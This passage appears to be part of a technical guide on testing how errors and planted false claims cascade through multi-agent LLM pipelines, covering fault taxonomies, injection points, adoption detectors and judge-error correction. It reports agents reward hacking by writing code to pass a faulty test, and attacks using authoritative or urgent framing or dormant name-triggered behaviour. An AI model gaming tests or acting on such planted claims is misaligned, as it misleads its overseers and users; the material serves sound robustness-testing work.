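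A sensible compromise is to run the 20 cells as a screen and then test every combination of a few dimensions. In published results, place of entry, topology and framing matter most often. Covering all combinations of those three takes 36 cells for one fault type and severity, or 2,160 runs with the same tasks and repetitions.

Some cells can't exist because the fault and the framing don't combine. A lost message, for example, has no wording to frame, so faults like this need a smaller table of their own. In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues have 15 fault types and three systems but report results for only 32 of the 45 combinations, partly because two of the systems have no communication module to disturb. Other cells may be empty because the injection tool doesn't support the fault. Seyedghorban and colleagues, for instance, list memory and coordination faults as future work for llmmas-otel. Testers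 should mark all these cells as impossible or untested so that readers don't mistake them for cells where nothing went wrong.

### Three sources of fault types

The fault types in the example come from thinking about one pipeline. Published lists can serve as a check on them, but they cover different kinds of things.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from 150 traces (records of complete runs). Their data set contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as a missing rule for when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or incorrect verification. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which uses MAST to label its own traces, adds that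 each mode typically emerges before, during or after execution. Knowing the phase helps testers choose where a fault should enter the pipeline, although some modes span several phases.

MAST describes what went wrong in finished runs, so many of its modes are outcomes to measure rather than faults to inject. A tester can inject "information withholding" by deleting a sentence from a handoff. But if the tester produces "incorrect verification" by instructing the reviewer to approve a wrong report, the test can't show whether the reviewer would have approved it without that instruction.

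A failure mode's frequency is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents disobeyed the task specification more often than they verified incorrectly (11.8% against 9.1%), but incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones for all three models. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some of that gap comes from the definition, because a checker can approve a wrong answer only if the answer it receives is wrong. The gap is still a reason to give errors that reach a check more cells than their frequency would suggest.

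MAST also reflects the systems that produced its traces. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private contexts, and three MAST modes have no counterpart there: loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition. MAST also omits some of these agents' failures, such as when no agent discovers that another one has the capability it needs.

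MAS-FIRE provides 15 faults that are ready to inject. Jia and colleagues took them from the research literature and divided them into faults within an agent (planning, memory, reasoning and action) and faults between agents (configuration, instructions and communication). To score robustness, they take the tasks a system solves without a fault and calculate the share it still solves with the fault injected. MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software in fixed steps, scored above 93% with duplicated, looping or misdirected messages. It scored 13.7% or less with contradictory or vague task instructions, and zero with an instruction to trust another agent unconditionally.

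Those results partly reflect the faults themselves. One instruction fault replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with a request to organise the data appropriately. If no other copy of the original request exists, no pipeline can recover it, and the only good response is to ask for clarification. Another calls for a 10% discount on orders over $100, with the discount never exceeding $5. Jia and colleagues call this contradictory, but a function could reasonably cap the discount at $5. The zero for unconditional trust is also odd, because MetaGPT solves 89% to 99% of these tasks without a fault. Its agents usually have correct work to trust, so the altered prompt probably did more than remove caution.

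Comparisons between systems in MAS-FIRE need similar care, because each system ran on its own benchmark. Jia and colleagues report that iterative designs neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear designs to fail. However, the iterative system answered questions about tables while the linear one wrote code, so the task may explain some of the difference. Camel, a pair of agents that shop on a simulated website, solved 33% to 38% of its tasks when no fault was injected. It might have failed many of those same tasks in a second fault-free run, which would lower its robustness score whichever fault was injected.

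*When Messages Go Wrong* has 29 categories, which the researchers produced by merging 57 descriptions from 31 standards, specifications and studies. Twenty of the categories are disturbances in the network and hardware below the agents, and two are groups of consequences. The other seven are faults that a receiving agent can observe: a message that is late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, repeated, outdated or out of order, or different in structure from what the receiver expects.

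For a suite about cascading, the seven are the useful part. In 3,600 runs with a disturbance at the lower levels, 36.0% showed no recorded symptom at the receiving agent. A fixed network delay appeared as either a late message (58.3%) or a timeout (41.7%). Unless the test is about the network, injecting the symptom directly at the receiving agent avoids runs in which the software absorbs the disturbance.

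None of the seven faults can substitute for the others. With the Flat pipeline, 99.6% of shopping runs failed when content was corrupted and 53.0% failed when it was incomplete. On SWE-bench, the set of software bugs, 3.1% of runs failed with corrupted content and all of them failed with incomplete content. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, and the incomplete messages lacked it.

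| | MAST | MAS-FIRE | *When Messages Go Wrong* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | 14 failure modes | 15 injectable faults | 7 faults visible to the receiver, 20 lower-level causes, 2 groups of consequences |
| Origin | Traces of real runs | Published studies | Standards, specifications and published studies |
| Best use | Checking a suite for missing kinds of failure | Starting quickly with many kinds of fault | Testing handoffs |
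| Main weakness | Many entries are outcomes | Some faults leave nothing to recover | Leaves out errors in a model's own reasoning |

For the filings pipeline, it makes sense to take the handoff faults from *When Messages Go Wrong*, add hallucination and lost constraints from MAS-FIRE, and then check which MAST modes the suite could never produce.

### Choosing the place of entry

Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find places where an error would matter. Richard and colleagues suggest a method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the loss to be avoided. The analyst then diagrams which components control which others and asks, for each control action, whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, stopped too soon, or continued too long. Finally, the analyst looks for information that could lead a component to take the dangerous action.

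In the filings example, the loss occurs when a reader acts on a false account of Boeing's costs, and the dangerous action is the reviewer's approval. The reviewer sees only the draft, so any earlier text that shapes the draft is a candidate entry point for a fault or attack. The reviewer's own instructions are another candidate, though a diagram of the messages would leave them out. The analysis gives no probabilities, but it gives a reason for each entry point that doesn't depend on where the injection tool happens to work.

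False information planted in an agent's system instructions can spread to nearly every agent in a pipeline. *From Spark to Fire* placed an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's system instructions in six frameworks, two each for chains, stars and meshes. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The teams had only three or four agents, and some included a reviewer. These results are probably close to the worst case, because the notice was plausible and carried the authority of the system instructions. Agents counted as adopting the notice if they repeated or relied on it, so the results don't show how often the final output was wrong.

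In a star, the infection rate depends heavily on which agent is given the error. With the error at the hub, the rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI. With the error at a leaf, one of the workers around the hub, it was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The lower rates may be explained by the fact that a worker's error has to get past the coordinator before it reaches anyone else. But if these rates are shares of agents, one infected worker in a team of four would already make 25%, so lower rates would mean that the worker often didn't adopt the error itself, perhaps because the coordinator never called on it. Testers should record whether the leaf took part in the run and adopted the error, so that they don't credit the hub with stopping an error when the worker was never called.

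Test designers also choose how many agents receive the error directly. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, compared with about 2 to 4 points for errors at one agent. The loss from shared errors varied between workflows. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the workflow with feedback. The largest model was the most accurate without errors in every configuration, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows when the shared input was wrong.

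When an error is in a shared source, more agents see it and fewer have a correct version. A tester can separate the two effects by giving the false text to two agents, then three, while the rest keep the correct text. This would require changing the design of the filings pipeline, where only the researcher currently reads the filing. A suite that injects errors at one agent but never in the shared source would probably make most pipelines look safer than they are.

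### The wording of a false claim

*From Spark to Fire* also tested false claims sent as ordinary messages. It used the same six frameworks on 20 tasks each in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, with three repetitions. At the start of each run, one message introduced the claim. The framing was plain, authoritative (the claim was approved or required by someone in charge) or urgent (the claim was the answer to a nonexistent security threat).

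The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs whose final output contains the planted error. For plain claims, it was 0% to 12% in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematics, where it was 46.7%. With authoritative or urgent framing, it rose to between 77% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was between 32% and 52%. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a star topology, so the type of topology would not have predicted the difference between them.

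Outside CrewAI, the average success rate was 98.0% with authoritative framing and 97.4% with urgent framing, which doesn't support the paper's claim that urgent framing raises the rate further. LangChain was more vulnerable to urgent claims and MetaGPT to authoritative ones. Including just one of the two framings in a coverage table would have caught nearly everything, but a suite with only plain claims would have made most of these pipelines look fairly safe.

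The reason framing works so well is less clear. The authoritative version turned the claim into an instruction suited to the agent's task, so it changed both what the agent had to do and how trustworthy the claim seemed. An agent may leave a plain claim out of the result because the task doesn't require it. Adding a fourth condition with a plainly worded instruction would help separate these explanations. A test of resistance to persuasion should keep the claim and the requested action fixed and change only the stated authority or urgency.

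### Behaviour that spreads by example

The faults so far have been false or missing information, but agents can also pick up ways of working from one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so correct code fails it. An agent can report the problem, or it can break the stated rules by writing code that produces the wrong answer, which is a form of reward hacking. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, although most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna.

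Working alone, 7% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. Some agents cheated even when the record was empty. An instruction explaining that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests was enough for 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and without that instruction.

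Cheating still spread after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. In another, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record also gives them a working method. The copying of rejected cheats points to the method, since rejected code carried no permission.

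Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so testing only one problem could have shown either rapid spread or none.

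The choice of model mattered as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where an accepted cheat was visible, while a single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish a lasting ranking of developers. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

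A version for the filings pipeline could use a shared folder of earlier reports. In the faulted run, one approved report includes an invented reason for a cost increase that the filing doesn't explain. In the clean run, the same report gives no reason. The test checks whether the writer then invents a reason when reporting on a different company. For this kind of fault, the coverage table lists the example's label (accepted, rejected or none) instead of framing. The example should come from a real run if possible. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so a handmade example may greatly understate how often agents copy the behaviour.

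### Searching for failures that nobody listed

A coverage table contains only what its author thought of. Fuzzing, an established software testing method, generates many varied inputs and checks for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the inputs that exercise something new and varies them further. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts coverage-guided fuzzing to systems with several agents.

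In FLARE, one agent reads the application's source code and extracts a specification of how the application's agents relate, what each should do, which tools they call and when the run should end. Another lists the possible behaviours within each of the application's agents and the possible sequences of agents. FLARE then starts with the application's predefined tasks and alters the user's request, the descriptions of what agents can do, or the order in which agents start. It runs each version and favours those that reach behaviours not yet covered. One agent compares the logs with the specification to find failures, and a second reviews the findings to remove false alarms.

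One of the faults it found was in an application that makes short videos. The director agent was supposed to produce the video and then end the run, but the configuration didn't let an agent speak twice in a row, so the run never ended. Planting false figures would be unlikely to reveal this fault.

On 16 open-source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the listed behaviours between agents, compared with 87.4% for the baseline methods. Within agents, it covered 91.1%, compared with 90.1% for the baselines. The abstract reports 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems, while the introduction reports 61, along with five crashes. The 61 most likely include the crashes. The baselines found between two and six crashes.

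A fuzzer can cover a pipeline's behaviours without covering its errors. For example, it can exercise the handoff from researcher to analyst a thousand times without a wrong figure ever passing through it. The 96.9% is also a share of a list that a language model wrote, so a behaviour missing from the list can't lower the score. Because FLARE alters agent descriptions and starting orders, a tester has to check that each failure also occurs in the original application. The number of failures depends on how long and where FLARE searched, so it can't be used as a failure rate. FLARE is more useful for finding new rows for the coverage table. Once it has found a failure, the tester can reproduce the cause as a controlled fault and compare the results with clean runs.

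### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Accidental faults don't change in response to a defence. If a tester samples real extraction errors and the pipeline stops 95% of them, the pipeline should stop about 95% of similar errors in use. But an attacker who sees a message fail can reword it, send it to another agent or wait for a later stage. *From Spark to Fire* leaves such attackers out of scope. Its attacks are single messages in prepared framings, sent at the start of the run.

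Persistence alone makes a difference. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of getting past the checks and an attacker can make 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. If they all depend on the same weakness, repeating the same wording adds little to the chance of success. But an adaptive attacker learns from each attempt, so later attempts may have a better than 5% chance of succeeding.

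A single reproducible success with a fixed list of attacks proves that a weakness exists. Rerunning the list after changing a prompt or model shows whether resistance to those attacks has improved or worsened. Testers can also use the list to compare two pipelines, as long as each attack can reach the corresponding place in both. If a listed attack succeeds in 95% of runs, an adaptive attacker with the same access should be able to do at least as well by using that attack.

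A low success rate, however, doesn't set an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. In the framing results, the same frameworks that mostly resisted plain claims failed to resist them when the wording changed. The goal of the attack can change too. Besides attacks that plant false information, *LumiMAS* (2025) includes attacks that a list of false claims wouldn't test. These make an agent's output unreadable to the rest of the system, lure the agent into following links repeatedly, or lie dormant until a condition tied to the agent's name is met.

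Richard and colleagues describe a case for trusting a system as claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two, and they find that the documented evidence supports narrow claims better than broad ones. Testing with a fixed list of attacks can support the claim that the pipeline delivered the planted error in no more than a stated share of runs, for these attacks, places of entry and models. Claiming that the pipeline is "resistant to attack" requires a search for attacks by someone who is trying to defeat it. The tester can give a person or a model a set number of attempts, show them how the pipeline responded to each one, and publish the number of attempts and the attacker's access along with the result. Attacks found this way can join the fixed list for later comparisons, but some should stay hidden from the people who build the defence, or the test will gradually become a measure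 of how well they have learned the list.

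## Detecting whether a stage has adopted the error

Once the altered figure reaches the analyst, a detector must check each later output for whether the stage that produced it adopted the figure. Different kinds of detectors make different mistakes, but they must all use the same definition of adoption so that their results can be compared.

### A definition that two annotators can apply

It is easy to recognise when a stage states the planted figure outright, but detecting reliance on the figure requires a test. *From Spark to Fire* defines an output as relying on a false claim if its conclusion or action would no longer hold with the claim removed from the agent's context or negated there.

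For a planted number, "removed or negated" leaves annotators too much room. Without any cost figure, a statement that costs rose is merely unsupported. A sharper test is to put the true value in place of the planted one and ask whether each statement still holds. In the Boeing example, the annotator needs the planted cost ($71.2 billion), the true cost ($63.1 billion) and the previous year's cost (about $65.7 billion). Here are four invented outputs:

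| Output | Adopted? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst: "Cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, up 8.3%." | Yes | It states the planted figure as true |
| Writer: "Rising costs put pressure on margins." | Yes | It gives no figure, but with $63.1 billion costs fell |
| Reviewer: "The $71.2 billion looks too high. Check the filing before publication." | No | It quotes the figure in order to question it |
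| Writer: "Costs came to about $71 billion, though we could not confirm this. We expect the increase to continue." | Yes | The forecast relies on the figure despite the hedge |

Annotators will probably disagree most about outputs that doubt the figure in one sentence and use it in another, so the instructions should state in advance that these outputs have adopted the error. Annotators should record the doubt in a separate field, because a run in which a stage's output expressed doubt is not a silent failure. A report that leaves out costs altogether has not adopted the error.

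The writer stage might have produced its line about rising costs even from the correct figure, perhaps because it tends to write such lines. Annotators should label the text as it stands and not try to guess the cause. They should also label clean runs, to show how often the line appears without the error. Before the main labelling starts, two people should independently label the same few dozen outputs, without knowing which runs had a defence, and then rewrite the instructions wherever they disagreed.

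### Scripts, classifiers, judges and people

Exact matching is repeatable and takes little compute, and it works well on the analyst's output, which usually repeats the figure as given. It misses "$71,200 million" unless the script converts units, and "about $71 billion" unless it allows for rounding. Misses become more common further down the pipeline because each stage rewrites the text. The tester can catch some of these by running the reference calculation with the planted value and adding the results, such as the 8.3% rise, to the search list. Exact matching can also produce false positives, such as counting the reviewer's "$71.2 billion looks too high" as adoption.

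A test can avoid the formatting problem by planting something that no stage would write by chance. To fit its model of how errors spread, *From Spark to Fire* used a random codeword with no meaning for the task and marked an agent as infected when its output contained the exact string. If the agent changed a capital letter or added a space, it counted as uninfected. This method gives a clear sign of copying but measures nothing else, because a stage has no reason to doubt a codeword and can't base a conclusion on one.

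An entailment classifier is a small model that estimates whether one text implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. To test for adoption, the classifier is given the stage's output as the first text and the planted claim as the second. It handles paraphrase and most plain negations well. It is weaker on numbers and on conclusions that require arithmetic, so derived claims such as "costs rose" need a separate check.

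Comparing a stage's output with its own input can't detect an adopted error, as Mishra (2026) explains in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*. An analyst who computes faithfully from the erroneous $71.2 billion produces text that agrees with the researcher's note, so the check passes. Mishra's verifier instead compares each output with the evidence retrieved at the start. On its own, it flagged 61.2% of the runs with a planted error in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, and 4.8% of clean runs. The runs were labelled by whether Mishra planted an error, so these rates don't show how well the verifier separates stages that adopted the error from stages that rejected it.

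Mishra's classifier reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so Mishra splits longer texts into overlapping windows and takes the lowest entailment score. This works when the evidence should support every part of the text. A test for adoption should take the highest score instead, because a stage can adopt an error in a single sentence.

A model judge is a language model given instructions and the planted claim. It can recognise reliance on the claim that a classifier would miss, but it can also report reliance where there is none. *From Spark to Fire* tested several detectors against human labels on whether factual statements, mostly from agents' logs, followed from known facts. GPT-4o-mini was right on 78.8% of the statements, a small version of the DeBERTa classifier on 71.2%, a larger version on 82.7%, and a measure of word overlap on 11.5%.

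The kinds of mistakes these detectors make matter more than the difference in their accuracy. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 52 statements, of which only eight followed from the facts. If that is right, GPT-4o-mini found seven of the eight but wrongly accepted nine others, while the small classifier found four and wrongly accepted one. If these error rates carried over to a suite in which 10% of outputs had adopted the error, GPT-4o-mini would flag about 27% of outputs and the small classifier about 7%. Eight statements are far too few to pin down either rate, but detectors with similar accuracy can give very different estimates of how often the same pipeline adopts an error.

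| Detector | Changed units and rounding | Paraphrase | Mention in order to reject | Reliance without statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | Misses them without conversion rules | Misses it | Counts it as adoption | Misses it, except for listed results |
| Entailment classifier | Unreliable | Mostly handles it | Can miss a rejection in a later sentence | Misses steps that need arithmetic |
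| Model judge | Mostly handles them | Handles it | Mostly handles it, but hedges can mislead it | Finds much of it, and some that isn't there |
| Human annotator | Handles them with a written rule | Handles it | Handles it | Handles it, but slowly and with lapses in long texts |

For the filings pipeline, it makes sense to run an exact match first, send the remaining outputs and every apparent match in the reviewer's text to a model judge, and have people label a random sample of all outputs.

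### A well-formed output can still be wrong

Many pipelines require each stage to answer in a fixed format such as JSON, and a program called a parser checks that the required fields are present. A report with an erroneous $71.2 billion in the cost field would still pass, because this check doesn't test whether the values are correct.

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, August 2026) tested how far format and content can diverge. It used 60 cases based on a US database of consumer complaints, each with four versions of the evidence: clean, compressed with loss of detail, partly missing, and conflicting. Each version went through a decision stage, an audit stage and an escalation stage, all using the model GLM-5.2. Of the $60 \times 4 \times 3 = 720$ calls, 713 left a usable record.

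| Evidence | Well-formed outputs (decision, audit, escalation) | Outputs scored as successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 51%, 52%, 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
| Compressed | 85%, 80%, 72% | 0% at every stage |
| Partly missing | 58%, 68%, 53% | 0% at every stage |
| Conflicting | 79%, 88%, 63% | 0% at every stage |

Every well-formed output counted as a success when the evidence was clean, but none did when it was damaged. In paired comparisons, the share of well-formed outputs was 7 to 37 percentage points higher with damaged evidence, though the 95% intervals for partly missing evidence include zero. Anyone who checked only whether outputs parsed would have concluded that the pipeline improved when its evidence got worse. About half the outputs from clean evidence were malformed, which left plenty of room for a rise, and Rahman doesn't claim that bad evidence improves formatting in general.

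The zeros should be interpreted more cautiously, because an output counted as successful if it was well formed and the model's own "validity judgment" field was positive. No person checked the outputs. An output that correctly reported damaged evidence may therefore have been scored as a failure. This may have happened often, since the audit stage reported degradation in all 141 of its well-formed outputs with damaged evidence. The escalation stage recorded no recovery in any of 112 well-formed cases, but that result also comes from the model's own fields. Such a field would be nearly useless for detecting adoption, because an analyst that accepts the $71.2 billion figure will also report that the evidence is fine.

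Malformed outputs need their own category in the results. If Rahman had dropped them, the study would have lost 48% to 58% of the clean outputs, depending on the stage, but only 12% to 47% of the others, and the two groups would no longer have contained the same cases. A judge or a person can often still read a malformed output and see whether it contains the planted figure.

### Auditing a model judge

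Yu and colleagues give a useful example of how to check a judge. Their judge grades the severity of errors in two versions of the same output, one from a run with a planted error and one from a run without it. It gives separate grades for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task.

Yu and colleagues first built a set of reference grades. Two expensive models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each graded the same 200 pairs of HotpotQA outputs with two prompts. One prompt started from the evidence, and the other from the agent's role and what had changed. They compared the two prompts within each model, then the two models with each other, and finally compared cheaper candidate judges with the average of all the reference grades.

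The measure was Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. For scores $x$ and $y$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, and covariance $s_{xy}$, it is

$\rho_c = \dfrac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$.

Unlike ordinary correlation, the concordance coefficient is lowered by differences in scale. Suppose the reference changes have a mean of two grades and a standard deviation of one, and a judge always reports half the change. The correlation is 1, but the concordance is 0.44.

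The two prompts agreed at 0.99 on factual errors and 0.89 on hallucination, while the two reference models agreed at 0.93 and 0.75. Agreement between the candidate judges and the reference reached 0.87 for factual error and 0.60 for hallucination. The hallucination figure may be lower partly because of the category itself, since even the reference models disagreed about it more. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro as their judge, partly for its cost. They concentrated on those two categories and demoted the other two to auxiliary measures. The reference models agreed fairly well on irrelevance (0.81), but the cheaper judges did not match them reliably, so a stable reference doesn't guarantee that an affordable judge can reproduce it.

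Yu and colleagues' main tests of how well their model predicts propagation used an earlier scoring procedure with all four categories. They state that the audit doesn't retroactively validate those measurements.

A larger weakness is that the reference consists of models. If GPT-5.6 and Claude both miss that "rising costs" depends on the planted figure, they agree perfectly, and a candidate that also misses it gets a high score. This is a realistic worry because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives evidence that accurate models tend to share mistakes. Human labels on a few hundred outputs would expose these shared mistakes. Unlike a concordance, they would also make it possible to measure the judge's sensitivity (the share of real adoptions it flags) and specificity (the share of non-adoptions it doesn't flag).

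The human-labelled sample has to include outputs that the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests, covering several models and attack methods, and found that judges with good published agreement often did little better than chance. But people labelled only the answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful. These answers were unusually hard to judge, so the tested judges' accuracy on all the answers would probably be higher. The labels also can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, which removes false alarms but doesn't add back the misses.

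The paper found that attacks trying thousands of variants can appear to succeed just because the judge raises false alarms. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in pipelines. If a pipeline has three later stages and the judge wrongly flags 5% of outputs, independently at each stage, about 14% of runs in which no stage adopted the error will still be flagged at least once.

### Correcting the observed rate

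When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the tester can correct the observed rate. The judge flags real adoptions at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and non-adoptions at a rate of one minus its specificity:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

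The correction comes from disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and derives an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the human labels and the test runs.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 12% of outputs without a defence and 6% with one. The corrected rates are

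$(0.12 + 0.95 - 1) / 0.75 = 9.3\%$ and $(0.06 + 0.95 - 1) / 0.75 = 1.3\%$.

After correcting for the judge's false alarms, the defence reduces the rate of error adoption by 86%, whereas the raw rates suggest a reduction of about half. The false alarms add nearly five percentage points to the raw rate in both conditions, and no defence against the planted error can remove them.

The 1.3%, however, is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. The corrected rate with the defence is zero if the specificity is really 0.94, and 2.6% if it is 0.96. At the original specificity of 0.95, an observed rate below 5% would give a negative corrected rate, which would result from either chance variation or a wrong estimate of the judge's errors.

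Clean runs provide an estimate of the judge's specificity without any labelling. No stage in a clean run has received the planted figure, so apart from rare coincidences, every adoption the judge reports there is a false alarm. Specificity is probably lower on faulted runs, which contain harder cases such as a reviewer quoting the figure to reject it, so people should label a sample of those cases as well.

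The judge may also be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to calibrate a judge, which then reads an unlimited number of outputs, with using the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, direct labelling gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven calibrated judges they tested. By their formula, direct labelling would also do slightly better for the 9.3% rate above, and for the 1.3% rate the calibrated judge's estimate would have nearly seven times the variance of the direct estimate. Estimating the judge's specificity from clean runs could reverse this result, provided the specificity is the same on faulted runs.

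### When a defence changes the text

The calculation above assumed the same sensitivity for both conditions, but a defence can easily make the two differ. For example, the defence in *From Spark to Fire* can pass on unverified claims tagged as uncertain. A judge may count a tagged claim as rejected even though the next stage uses it.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the output could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by as much as 0.24 on the same data set. In the filings pipeline, a shift of that size could make a useless defence look effective. If a defence left adoption at 9.3% but made the writer hedge more, so that the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.56, the judge would flag 9.8% of outputs instead of 12%. Correcting both rates with the old sensitivity would give estimated adoption rates of 9.3% without the defence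 and 6.3% with it, so the defence would appear to prevent almost a third of adoptions. The correction would exaggerate the apparent improvement, since the raw rate would fall by only 19%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a judge's unequal error rates reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the correction for judge error, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where zero means the judge does no better than guessing. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Calibrating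 the judge separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was better.

Fiedler had more success with PPI++. This method takes the average human label on a sample of one model's answers, then adds the judge's average on all of that model's answers minus its average on the sample. It gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In the biology case, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 14.9 points, about three times the true value. Any method gets little information from a judge that can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

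A test suite compares the pipeline with and without the defence. People should label a separate sample of outputs from each version, and the report should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each. Fiedler's checklist for such reports also includes the correction method, the size and design of the labelled sample, and the sources of uncertainty that each interval covers. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between the two versions, the tester should not use the same values to correct both.

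A shared correction can also mislead when the judge's error rates are similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in judge quality between the two models included zero, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two pipelines have nearly the same adoption rate, human labels on both are safer evidence than any corrected judge scores.

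## Measuring how far an error travels

Once every stage's output has an adoption label, a tester can measure how far an error traveled. Testers use several measures, which can give quite different impressions of the same run, so it helps to calculate them all by hand once.

### One run, six measures

The following log is invented. It extends the filings pipeline with one round of feedback and a summariser, which writes the text the reader gets. The tester changed Boeing's cost from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion before it reached the analyst. The reviewer sent the first draft back to the writer, and the summariser read both the second draft and the analyst's table.

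| Stage | What the output contains about costs | Adopted? | Wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Researcher, as delivered | $71.2 billion | Planted | 1 of 10 |
| 2. Analyst | $71.2 billion, up 8.3% | Yes | 2 of 8 |
| 3. Writer, first draft | A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion, caused by supply problems and squeezing margins | Yes | 4 of 16 |
| 4. Reviewer | A question about where the 8.3% comes from | No | 0 of 2 |
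| 5. Writer, second draft | Nothing | No | 0 of 12 |
| 6. Summariser | A rise of 8.3% | Yes | 1 of 4 |

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in this run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade radius | How many later stages did the error corrupt? | 3 of 5 |
| Error coverage | What share of the agents hold the error at a given time? | 25%, 50%, 50%, 25% and 50% after stages 2 to 6 |
| Amplification | Is there more error at the end than at the start? | 1.0 by number of wrong claims, 2.5 by their share |
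| Recovery rate | How often does an agent that adopted the error drop it again? | 1 of 3 agents, or 1 of the 1 that had another turn |
| Time to detection | How long does it take until a stage signals a problem? | 3 stages |
| Silent failure | Did the run fail without any signal? | No |

The cascade radius, which *OrchestraBench* also reports, depends on how many stages follow the error. In this pipeline, an error planted in the researcher's output can corrupt five later stages, while an error planted in the second draft can corrupt only one. Corrupting the first draft, which no reader sees, also adds as much to the radius as corrupting the summary. Testers should therefore report the number of later stages along with the radius, and record separately whether the final output was wrong.

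Error coverage in this run is the share of the four agents after the researcher whose latest output contains the error. It falls when the writer drops the figure and rises again when the summariser picks it up from the analyst's table. A rise after a fall suggests that a correction missed a copy of the error. But coverage doesn't show which agents hold the error. At 25% coverage, the error spoils the result if it is in the summariser's output, but not if it is only in the analyst's. Counting every agent that ever adopted the error would give a final coverage of 75% instead of 50%.

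Over many runs, the tester should compute the same measures for the clean runs and compare the two sets.

### Amplification and recovery

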